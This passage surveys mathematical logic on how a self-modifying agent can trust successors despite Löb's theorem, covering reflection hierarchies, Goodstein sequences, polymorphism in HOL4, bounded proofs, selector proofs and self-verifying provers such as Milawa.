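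An agent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, because T+ω contains the soundness axioms for every such level, but it cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T+ω. The agent must therefore choose a particular finite level, say a million, at its first rewrite, and at most a million more rewrites can follow. An agent at level ω+1 can delay this choice by one rewrite. An agent at ω·2 can first drop to ω plus a million, count down to ω, and then choose a second finite number.

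The chain ends however high the agent starts, because ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every strictly decreasing sequence of them is finite. A chain that starts at ω can be arbitrarily long, but it is still finite.

Alan Turing introduced hierarchies of this kind in 1939, and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962. They climbed the levels to prove more theorems, whereas an agent that builds successors has to descend. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) mention Turing and Feferman's result that, in a rather technical sense, such sequences prove every true sentence of arithmetic. The result does not escape Gödel's theorem, because it depends on how the ordinals are described.

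A computer needs a program that lists the levels, and many different programs can describe the same ordinal. Suppose we want to prove that every number passes some mechanical check. Turing wrote a program that lists levels 0, 1, 2, … for as long as the numbers pass. If a number fails, the program instead adds to the list a level above the whole list. The listed theory then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The next level up includes the axiom that the listed theory is consistent, which implies that no number fails. If every number does pass, the program is just an unusual description of ω, and the proof takes place at level ω+1. But we can know that the program describes an ordinal only if we already know that every number passes. An agent that accepted a theory because it was labelled "level ω+1" would also be accepting any assumptions hidden in the description.

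Working proof software has used numbered levels too. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, in 1990 Allen and colleagues gave the Nuprl system a rule for inferring φ from a proof that φ is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof that φ is provable may use the rule only at lower levels.

### What one level is worth

An agent that goes down from PA+1 to PA can no longer prove some facts about provability, or some ordinary facts about whole numbers. The best-known example of the second kind comes from Reuben Goodstein's 1944 work on a type of number sequence.

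To start a Goodstein sequence at 4, write 4 in base 2, including the exponent, which gives 2². Replace every 2 with a 3 to get 3³ = 27, then subtract 1 to get 26. Write 26 in base 3, replace each 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. The base goes up by one at every step.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
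| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. The ordinals in the last column show why. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, since ω stands in for the base in every row, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must reach 0. The agent is limited to finitely many rewrites for the same reason.

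For each number, PA proves that its Goodstein sequence ends, but in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove that all Goodstein sequences end. The proof with ordinals needs taller towers of ωs as the starting number grows. PA can handle any particular height, but it can't handle all heights in one proof.

PA does, however, prove "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends". Uniform reflection removes the inner "PA proves", so PA+1 proves that every Goodstein sequence ends. Neither the soundness schema for one sentence at a time nor the consistency of PA would be enough.

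A hypothetical machine lets a user type in any number and pays out when that number's sequence ends. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that the machine always pays eventually. Its successor, which reasons in PA, can prove this only for one number at a time.

### An infinite list of sound theories

Each theory in the chain must be weaker than the one before, and closing the chain into a circle, so that the last agent trusts the first, does not avoid this. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain why in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. If each theory in a circle proves the next one consistent, the first can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

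An infinite list has no last theory. The Procrastination Theorem rules out an infinite list of sound theories that each prove the next one fully sound. Fallenstein describes a list, found with Paul Christiano in 2013, that asks for less. Its theories are

Tₙ = PA + (Guard(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

Con(Tₙ₊₁) is the sentence "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", and Guard(n) is the sentence "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate.

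If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify Guard(n) by calculation for any particular n, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove that Guard(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. It therefore cannot prove that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent, so the argument that showed the naive waterfall to be inconsistent does not apply. PA cannot rule out some large number at which the guard fails and the chain of trust stops, although no such number exists if ZFC is consistent.

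The theories on the list still have to be proved consistent. Fallenstein does this by considering what would happen if the guard failed.

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1.
2. Guard(n) is then false, and PA can verify this. The extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
3. Guard(n − 1) is true, so Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent". Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀.
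4. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
5. Now suppose that T₀ is in fact inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by checking the contradiction, and with step 4 it would prove its own consistency. ZFC would then be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove that it was. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent as well. Every axiom added to PA is therefore true, and all the theories are sound if PA is.

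Fallenstein adds that the guard can look for contradictions in T₀ instead of ZFC. We then need to assume only that PA is consistent, that PA plus this assumption is consistent, and so on through the finite levels.

Logicians had already found lists of this kind. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with proving that a computer can generate an infinite list of sound theories that each prove the next one consistent, but that no such list of consistent theories exists if PA also proves that every theory on it proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh also reproduce a list by Albert Visser with a similar guard, in which each theory proves uniform reflection for the next. Like the theories on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's list, Visser's are consistent but unsound.

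### Goals that a consistent successor can serve

An agent needs more than the consistency of its successor's theory, but for some goals consistency is enough to supply the rest. Let ψ(k, l) be a condition on two numbers that a program can always settle. A consistent theory that includes PA is always right when it proves that every number passes a mechanical check, and PA can prove this. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it proves

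∀k (□ₙ₊₁(∀l ψ(k, l)) → ∀l ψ(k, l)).

The number k can stand for an action that the parent has not foreseen. Let ψ(k, l) mean "if the successor takes action k, the AI does not destroy the world up to time l". If a computer can simulate the environment, a program can decide whether ψ(k, l) holds for any given k and l. If the successor acts only when Tₙ₊₁ proves its action safe at every time l, the parent can conclude that the action really is safe without knowing which action it will be. The successor can approve an agent that reasons in Tₙ₊₂ on the same grounds. The index goes up at each rewrite, so it never runs out.

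In the procrastination paradox, the excuse for not pressing the button was that some later agent would press it. That sentence begins with "there is" instead of "for all", so Tₙ does not allow the parent to accept it just because the successor has proved it.

Safety goals fit the required form easily, but a comparison of expected utilities seems not to. Fallenstein and Soares show how to make one fit when the agent discounts the future. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility at step t after the agent observes o and takes action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The suggester now has to prove that

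Σ γₜ EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ EU(o, f(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps and f(o) is the default action. This is equivalent to the following statement about finite stretches of time. For all m and m′,

Σ_{t≤m} γₜ EU(o, a, t) + Σ_{t>m} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤m′} γₜ EU(o, f(o), t).

The left side gives the proposed action the highest possible utility at every step after m. The right side gives the default nothing after m′. If the proposed action falls short even with this advantage, it really is worse. If it is worse by any amount, taking m and m′ large enough will show it, because the weights still to come shrink towards 0. When the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are all fractions that a computer can calculate, a program can check the inequality for any given m and m′. (A single number l can encode both.)

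For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The default brings utility 0.6 at every step, for a total of 0.6. A proposed action brings utility 1 at the first step and 0 from then on, for a total of 0.5. After five steps, the proposed action has earned 0.5 and can earn at most 0.03125 more. The default has already earned 0.58125, so a short calculation is enough to show that the proposed action is worse.

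This form also protects against some false axioms. The theory U, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, led an agent to give up a sure $1 for a search that never paid out. With discounting, that plan fails the test at some finite time. U is consistent, so it cannot prove the false claim that the plan passes. A parent that reasons in Tₙ could therefore approve a successor that reasons in U, and the successor's comparisons would still be correct. But U proves that every theory that includes PA is inconsistent, so this successor could not approve another that reasons in such a theory, and the chain would end early.

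### What the infinite list costs

Each Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove, so the theories keep getting weaker. Fallenstein uses a standard measure of strength, which assigns an ordinal to each theory, to argue that the loss is limited. These ordinals never increase along the list and cannot decrease infinitely often, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory on the list has the same ordinal as PA.

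That would leave the agents with roughly the mathematical strength of PA from the start. None of them can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, because the only axioms they add to PA are true sentences of the form "every number passes this check", and no collection of such sentences is enough to prove Goodstein's result. The agents can rewrite themselves any number of times, but they give up the extra strength that the first level above PA would have provided.

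Łełyk and Walsh report that there are also infinite lists of theories in which each theory is sound for statements of the form "for every k there is an l such that ψ(k, l)" and proves that the next theory is too. Such statements include the claim that a program finishes on every input. The two also report that no computer can generate such a list for statements with one more alternation of "for every" and "there is". The false sentence in the Procrastination Theorem is just beyond this limit. It is the claim that there is a later agent for which no number encodes a proof that excuses it from pressing.

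The theories are also peculiar. Pakhomov and Walsh observe that the theories mathematicians use in practice fall into a well-ordered sequence by consistency strength, and that every known endless descent uses artificial ones. Fallenstein's guard is artificial in this way, because whether the number 50 encodes a contradiction in ZFC has nothing to do with whether the fiftieth successor is trustworthy. The list shows that unlimited approval is possible for safety goals, but it gives no reason for trust that a designer would recognise.

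### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling has another method, which they call parametric polymorphism. It allows every agent to reason in the same theory. They add to a theory such as PA a constant κ that stands for some whole number, with no axiom to say which. Call the enlarged theory Tκ and write □ for provability in it. The new axioms are

κ > 0 → ∀b (□φ(b, κ) → φ(b, κ − 1)).

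This is uniform reflection, except that κ drops by one. If Tκ proves a statement about κ, and κ is not 0, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

An agent can use this to choose its actions. Let Safe(b, m) mean that if the agent takes action b now, no disaster happens in the next m steps, counting the present one. The agent takes an action b only if Tκ proves Safe(b, κ). Otherwise it takes a default action that it knows is always harmless. Suppose it is deciding whether to spend the present step building a successor with the same theory and rule. Here is a simplified version of how it approves doing so.

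| Line | Theorem of Tκ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If κ = 0, then Safe(build, κ) | There are no steps to cover |
| 2 | If the successor takes b, then □Safe(b, κ) or b is the harmless default | The successor's code |
| 3 | If κ > 0 and the successor takes b, then Safe(b, κ − 1) | Line 2 and the new axiom |
| 4 | No disaster happens during the present step | The model of the environment |
| 5 | If κ > 0, then Safe(build, κ) | One step from line 4 and κ − 1 steps from line 3 |
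| 6 | Safe(build, κ) | Lines 1 and 5 |

The parent loses one step of assurance when it relies on the successor's proof, but the step it has checked itself makes up for this. The successor can approve another copy in the same way, and no theory in the chain is weaker than the one before it.

Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. When φ is 0 = 1, the new axiom yields only "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". If a designer added κ > 0 to the axioms of Tκ, the resulting theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

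The proof that Tκ is consistent is short and assumes that the original theory is true of the whole numbers. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n. Let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(b, κ), then φ(b, n) is true. This is what the new axiom requires, because κ − 1 is now n. By induction, the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, so Tκ is consistent.

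From outside the theory, we can show that if Tκ proves Safe(b, κ), then Safe(b, n) is true for every n, so no disaster ever happens. The agent itself can prove only that no disaster happens for κ steps, and it cannot prove that κ is at least 1. It is hard to say what κ would represent in a real agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe these axioms.

The unknown number κ also works as a deadline. Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove that someone will press the button within κ + 1 steps. If it presses the button now, that holds for any κ. If it waits for a copy of itself to press it later, the proof fails when κ is 0, because the present step is then the only one allowed. The agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it cannot justify waiting.

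### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

The later version, model polymorphism, replaces κ with something that mathematicians already study. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), which can express statements about functions and sets as well as numbers. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, Kumar and collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for a sentence to be provable in HOL and for a structure to be a model of HOL.

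Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle has two parts. One is a theorem that whatever HOL proves is true in every model of HOL. The other is a procedure that builds a particular model in which a given sentence φ has the same meaning as it does outside the model. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, so φ is true outside it too. HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot build such a model without a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that is larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set, and larger than any union of fewer than that many smaller sets. A set of this size can hold a model of set theory, which is enough to build a model of HOL.

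A single use of this principle is not enough for a self-modifying system, because the proof inside HOL cannot assume the inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, the designers need to justify it only once. If updates can change it, each version has to justify trusting the next, so the reflection principle has to work repeatedly.

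Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, with room for HOL's basic objects at the bottom. Let Safe(t, v) now mean that version v, together with any versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only after checking a proof of

∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that if HOL proves this, then

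∀t (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

Trusting the proof costs one extra cardinal. To verify the first version, v₀, its designers can argue as follows.

1. Verify directly that v₀ behaves safely until its first update. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. From the code of v₀, any version v that it installs has a proof of the required statement.
3. If LCA(t + 1) holds, the reflection principle gives Safe(t, v) for every such v.
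4. The first update leads to v, and v is safe for t more. So if LCA(t + 1) holds, Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds.
5. Lines 1 and 4 together give ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)).

Line 5 is what v₀ requires of an update. The same argument works inside HOL, so v₀ can approve a copy of itself, or a different version whose replacement mechanism has been verified in the same way. The extra cardinal makes up for the extra update, much as the step the parent had checked made up for the drop from κ to κ − 1. The technique is called "model polymorphism" because the proof builds a slightly different model for each t.

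The software that automates the reflection principle has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It can produce reflection theorems for true sentences and for false ones, which are the cases where Löb's theorem causes trouble. Fallenstein and Kumar left its use in an actual self-modifying system for future work.

To conclude that v₀ is safe for every number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in some model of HOL if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity. Set theorists often assume that such a cardinal exists, but ZFC cannot prove it. If this assumption were wrong and HOL could refute LCA(5), the requirement would not restrict the system's behavior from the fifth update on, since a sentence of the form "if LCA(5), then …" would be true whatever followed "then". The system could install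 a version that behaved safely for four updates and overwrote the file after the fifth.

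## Limited claims that a theory can prove about itself

An agent can also keep its theory unchanged and claim less about it. PA cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but for any given length, it can prove this about proofs up to that length. It can also prove weaker statements about all its proofs, or about the proofs that some other checker accepts. Each of these statements drops part of □φ → φ, and its usefulness depends on which part it drops.

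### Proofs up to a fixed length

Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". For any particular number k and any particular sentence φ, PA proves

□ₖφ → φ.

There are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, and PA can check each of them. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and therefore □ₖφ → φ. If none of them is, PA can verify that by calculation, so it proves ¬□ₖφ, and therefore □ₖφ → φ. So we know that PA proves the implication without knowing which case holds.

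In the task with two registers, the parent got stuck because it could not rule out that its successor would one day prove that 3 × 5 = 12. Suppose the successor considers only proofs of up to a million symbols. If PA is consistent, it can prove that none of these proofs shows that 3 × 5 = 12. It can also prove the corresponding statement for all pairs of numbers at once, because a proof about x and y must contain both numbers written out, and only finitely many pairs fit into a million symbols.

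Checking the strings one by one is infeasible. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and a parent that checked them all would have done the successor's search itself. Much shorter proofs use partial truth definitions. PA has no formula that means "true" for all its sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity it has one for sentences up to that level. PA can use such a formula to show that the axioms in a short proof are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that the last line is therefore true.

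In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Pavel Pudlák considers the statement that no proof of n symbols or fewer in a theory leads to a contradiction. The theory's own shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. For a large class of natural theories, the length of that proof is also at most polynomial in n. The statement itself is much shorter, because writing n takes only about log n symbols.

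A parent that is allowed to use the longer proof can therefore approve a successor whose proofs have a fixed length limit. The successor may not be able to approve a copy of itself, because approving a limit of k symbols may take a proof of more than k symbols. For instance, if it took k² symbols, an agent limited to 10¹² symbols could approve one limited to 10⁶, which could approve one limited to 1,000.

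Such claims seem harder to prove about a stronger theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about T plus the consistency of T. So even with a limit on length, approving a successor with a stronger theory would probably require very long proofs. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a similar conjecture that if someone trusts only a theory weaker than PA, any proof they accept would rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself.

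PA's proof of the bounded claim also gives an outsider no reason to rely on PA. If PA had a 500-symbol proof of a contradiction, it would still prove □₅₀₀⊥ → ⊥, because it would prove everything. A parent that already relies on PA can still use the claim to rely on a successor.

### One proof for every length

The obvious next step is to prove the claim for all k at once:

∀k (□ₖφ → φ).

Every proof has some length, so this is equivalent to □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem applies. But an agent might want a slightly different statement, in which the conclusion depends on the limit. Let p(k) be "the successor with limit k causes no disaster". Perhaps PA could prove that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true.

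Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that this doesn't help. He works with theories like PA that can write numbers in binary and use abbreviations. If such a theory proves

∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k̂ for which it proves p(k) for every k above k̂. So the theory can prove the general claim only if it can also prove that every successor with a large enough limit is safe, whatever that successor goes on to prove.

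The argument follows Löb's, with a count of symbols added. Critch allows for different rates of growth, but the idea is easier to see with √k. We assume that a proof that another proof exists is at most a constant times as long as that other proof, which Critch thinks is reasonable for real theorem provers.

1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)".
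2. Suppose L(k) does have a proof that short. Another proof, longer by a constant factor, shows that the short one exists. Together they prove p(k), and when k is large the combined proof has fewer than k symbols.
3. By the assumption about p, it follows that p(k) is true. So for every large k, if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k). That is what L(k) says, so L(k) holds for every large k.
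4. Everything up to here is a single proof of fixed length. To get L(k) for one particular k, we only have to add a few lines containing that number, which takes about log k symbols. For large k the total is below √k.
5. So L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, and by step 3, p(k) is true.

The case argument for a fixed k avoids this because it gives a different proof for each k, and the proofs get longer as k grows. Step 4 needs a single proof that works for every k.

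Critch applies the theorem to a case where its result is welcome. Two programs play a game once, and each can read the other's code. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBotₖ looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough. To see why, let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true, so the theorem applies. One might expect each copy to wait for the other until both searches run out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong or gave an invalid argument. Critch extends the result to pairs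 of agents with different code, whereas in an earlier design by Moshe Tennenholtz a program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself.

FairBot can make p(k) true by acting on a proof of it, but a successor that proves 3 × 5 = 12 can't make the equation true by writing the numbers in the registers.

### Consistency as a series of statements

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency one derivation at a time. He treats consistency as a series of statements, one for each number that might encode a proof of 0 = 1, instead of as a single universal sentence. He traces this view to David Hilbert, who wanted an operation that could be applied to any given derivation and a proof that the operation always succeeds.

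Artemov calls a proof of this kind a selector proof. It consists of a procedure s, the selector, that produces a proof of each statement in the series, and one finite proof in PA that s never fails. Write x:φ for "x encodes a proof of φ". Then PA proves

∀x [s(x) : ¬(x:⊥)].

Given a derivation D, the selector computes the complexity of the formulas in D and picks a partial truth definition that covers them. It then builds a proof that every line of D is true by that definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 does not occur in D. Because each derivation gets its own truth definition, no single definition has to cover them all.

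The obvious objection is that Artemov's theorem doesn't establish the usual consistency sentence, ∀x ¬(x:⊥). It shows only that PA proves each instance of that sentence, and PA would need uniform reflection to get from the instances to the sentence itself.

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, replies that the usual sentence is too strong. PA already proves every statement in the series, so adding the series to PA changes nothing, while adding the sentence gives a stronger theory. In his view the sentence also covers the extra "numbers" of nonstandard models, which encode no actual derivation. But every sentence of PA that begins "for every number" covers them too, including the theorem that every number is a sum of four squares, and mathematicians don't usually conclude that such a sentence fails to express what they meant.

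Another objection is that the result is too easy to obtain. In 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out on a mailing list that a theory much weaker than PA can prove that PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom proves, of each n, that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov's own paper had considered and rejected, which requires only that a proof exist and not that there be a procedure for finding it.

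Requiring a procedure does not remove the problem. The simpler of the two procedures that Grobner distinguishes, which works even for inconsistent theories, fits the formal definition of a selector. Artemov's 2024 paper calls this procedure's output from a contradiction a fake proof. He excludes it by first requiring an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency. The formal version then serves only to check that the argument uses nothing beyond PA. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) adds that rejecting Rosser's consistency statement, as is traditional, depends on a similar judgement. That seems a fair answer between logicians, but it does not help a verifier that can check only the formal part, because that verifier would also accept the fake selector.

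Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly how much the formal part is worth. Let F(x) be a property that a mechanical check can settle for each x. Then PA has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

If F(x) is "x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", this becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is a truth of logic. The result also implies, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed earlier, that PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, although it has one for some slightly weaker extensions. Using selectors to prove things about other selectors does not raise this limit. Gadsby also proves that if some finite set of PA's axioms sufficed for all the proofs a selector produces, PA would prove the universal sentence. The proofs that Artemov's selector builds must therefore use more and more of PA's axioms.

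Artemov's 2026 paper claims that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. For a parent judging a successor, they change very little. If the parent has a derivation in front of it, it can see whether the last line is 0 = 1 just by looking. A related fact is more useful: for any particular number n and sentence φ, PA proves

(n:φ) → φ,

by the same two cases as before. Once the successor hands over an actual proof, the parent can check it and accept the conclusion. Selector proofs do not supply the single theorem about all future proofs that the parent needs before it builds the successor, because, as Artemov himself stresses, they add no new theorems to PA.

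### A new checker that proves nothing new

Someone who wants to replace one proof checker with a faster one may not need to know that the new one proves only truths. It may be enough that the new one proves nothing the old one couldn't. If A is the old checker and B is the new one, the claim is

□_B φ → □_A φ,

for every φ. To prove it in A, one shows that each kind of step B accepts can be broken down into steps A accepts, and then argues by induction on the length of B's proof. Löb's theorem does not get in the way, because the claim says nothing about whether φ is true. If B is an exact copy of A, the claim is simply □φ → □φ.

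Jared Davis built a theorem prover called Milawa around this idea. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes its starting point, a small proof checker called Level 1 that accepts only the most primitive steps of reasoning. Davis considers Level 1 simple enough for people to establish its soundness by reading and discussing it. *A "Self-Verifying" Theorem Prover* (Davis and Moore, 2009) lays out its logic, which has a short list of rules and 52 axioms about the programming language Lisp. One axiom is that the first item of the pair (x, y) is x.

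Level 2 accepts some larger steps, Level 3 accepts even larger ones, and Level 11 is a full theorem prover that searches for proofs by itself. Davis used Level 11, before anyone had reason to trust it, to find proofs that each level is faithful to Level 1. He then used software to translate these proofs into forms that the lower levels accept. Level 1 checks the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checks the proof about Level 3, and so on. Working in stages keeps the proofs manageable, though the whole project still takes about 13,000 theorems and several gigabytes of files.

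As Moore explains in *Milawa*, this means that if the new prover accepts a formula as a theorem, there is a proof of it that the trusted checker would accept, leaving aside limits on memory and time. Nobody has to produce that proof, which might be far too long to write down.

An agent could use the same rule to replace its own checker. Suppose it acts on whatever its current checker accepts, and installs a new checker whenever the current one accepts a proof that the new one is faithful to it. It can do this any number of times without moving to a weaker theory. Its proofs get shorter and its searches faster, but it never learns or acts on a conclusion that the original checker could not have reached.

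This is weaker than what the suggester-verifier agent needs. Faithfulness lets that agent infer □_A φ from □_B φ, but the agent still cannot infer φ from □_A φ. The replacement rule works only if the designers build it in and have their own reasons for trusting A.

If A is bad, a faithful B is just as bad. A checker for U, the consistent theory with a false axiom, would install faster checkers for U. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) makes the same point about software faults. A bug in a theorem prover may let someone prove that the prover has no bugs. Using A to verify B requires trust in A, even when A and B are the same program.

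### Proving that a checker is sound

Proving that Milawa's theorems are true requires another system. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, used HOL4, the proof checker that Fallenstein and Kumar also used. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows that logic. Their earlier paper with the same title gives the kernel's size as 2,000 lines of Lisp. They then combined this proof with their earlier verification of a Lisp system of about 7,500 lines of machine code. The final theorem is that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on this Lisp system. Readers who accept this theorem are relying on HOL4 and on the formal model of the processor.

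John Harrison had tried something closer to self-verification in 2006 with HOL Light, a prover with a kernel of about 400 lines. He wanted to prove in HOL Light that its own logic is sound. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so he proved two related results instead. He added an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets, and in this stronger logic he proved that the original logic is consistent. In the original logic, he proved the consistency of a weaker version that lacks the axiom of infinity, which provides infinite sets. Milawa could verify a prover for its full logic because the proof only had to show that the prover was faithful to the logic, not that its theorems were true.

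The program also has to implement the logic correctly. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which describes a prover designed to verify itself down to machine code, calls the HOL Light work the earliest case its author knows of in which a prover verified its own implementation. It also notes that nobody had verified OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, or the translation of the OCaml program into logical definitions, and that a user could make the prover unsound by altering strings that were supposed to stay fixed. An agent that inspects a successor's code would have to close similar gaps, whatever its theory can prove about itself.

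### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Dan Willard spent many years on theories that prove their own consistency. They can do this because they are weaker than PA. In PA, any two numbers have a product, so x × y always denotes a number. Willard's theories can express that z is the product of x and y, and they can prove that 15 is the product of 3 and 5, but they don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, or in logicians' terms, that multiplication is total.

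Multiplication matters here because it makes numbers grow quickly. If we start with 2 and repeatedly add the result to itself, we reach 2,048 after ten steps. If we multiply the result by itself instead, we reach a number with 309 digits. Proofs about proofs need very large code numbers, and a theory without multiplication often can't show that those numbers exist.

Willard's best-known theories keep addition total and make a claim about one kind of proof, the semantic tableau. A tableau proof assumes that its conclusion is false and breaks this assumption into simpler parts until every branch contains a contradiction. We can't prove a lemma and then use it in a tableau proof, so we can't simply combine tableau proofs of φ → ψ and φ into one of ψ. We have to build a new proof without the lemma, and it can be enormously longer. D2 is the condition that such a proof always exists, and a theory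 that can't guarantee that large numbers exist has trouble proving it.

The consistency proof takes one line. Like PA\*, each of these theories has an axiom about the theory that contains it. Here the axiom states that no tableau proof derives 0 = 1 from all the axioms, including this one. Unlike PA\*, which is inconsistent, Willard's theories are consistent, but we know this from his proofs about them and not from the axiom. Willard (2011) notes in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* that the method for tableau proofs no longer works if the underlying theory also assumes that multiplication is total.

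An agent that reasons in such a theory can prove that an exact copy of itself has a consistent theory, at least for tableau proofs. In exchange, it loses a good deal of ordinary reasoning. It can't prove that a program which squares its input always gives an answer, although it can work out the answer for any input small enough to handle. General statements about expected utility also need care, because they involve multiplying probabilities by utilities. Willard offers some reassurance by showing that his theories can treat an idealised form of a computer's floating-point multiplication as total. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the number of digits doesn't keep growing.

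The successor would also have to avoid lemmas, because the parent's consistency claim would not cover proofs that use them. The parent would also know only that the successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's agents could derive a safety guarantee from consistency, because PA can prove that a successor with a consistent theory is right whenever it proves that an action passes every check. That argument requires the parent's theory to show that certain longer proofs exist, which a theory chosen because it cannot guarantee that large numbers exist generally cannot do.

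## Assertibility, belief and commitment in place of proof of truth

An agent can rely on its own proofs without adding the soundness schema to its theory T. It can follow a rule instead:

having proved □φ, conclude φ.

The rule and the schema □φ → φ look like two ways of writing the same thing, but they have very different effects.

### A rule and an axiom

If T is sound and proves □φ, then □φ is true, so T has a proof of φ. A program could find that proof by checking 1, 2, 3, … until it reached a number that encodes one. The rule therefore adds no new theorems, but it saves the agent a search that might take longer than the age of the universe.

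The schema does add theorems. T plus the schema for T proves that T is consistent, which T alone cannot do. As *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes, adding reflection to a consistent theory always gives a larger one. The extra strength comes from reasoning about suppositions. An agent with the schema can argue "suppose my successor has proved φ; then φ", whereas an agent with only the rule must first prove □φ. An agent reading a result from a reliable theorem prover can prove □φ, but a parent deciding whether to build a successor cannot, because the successor hasn't proved anything yet.

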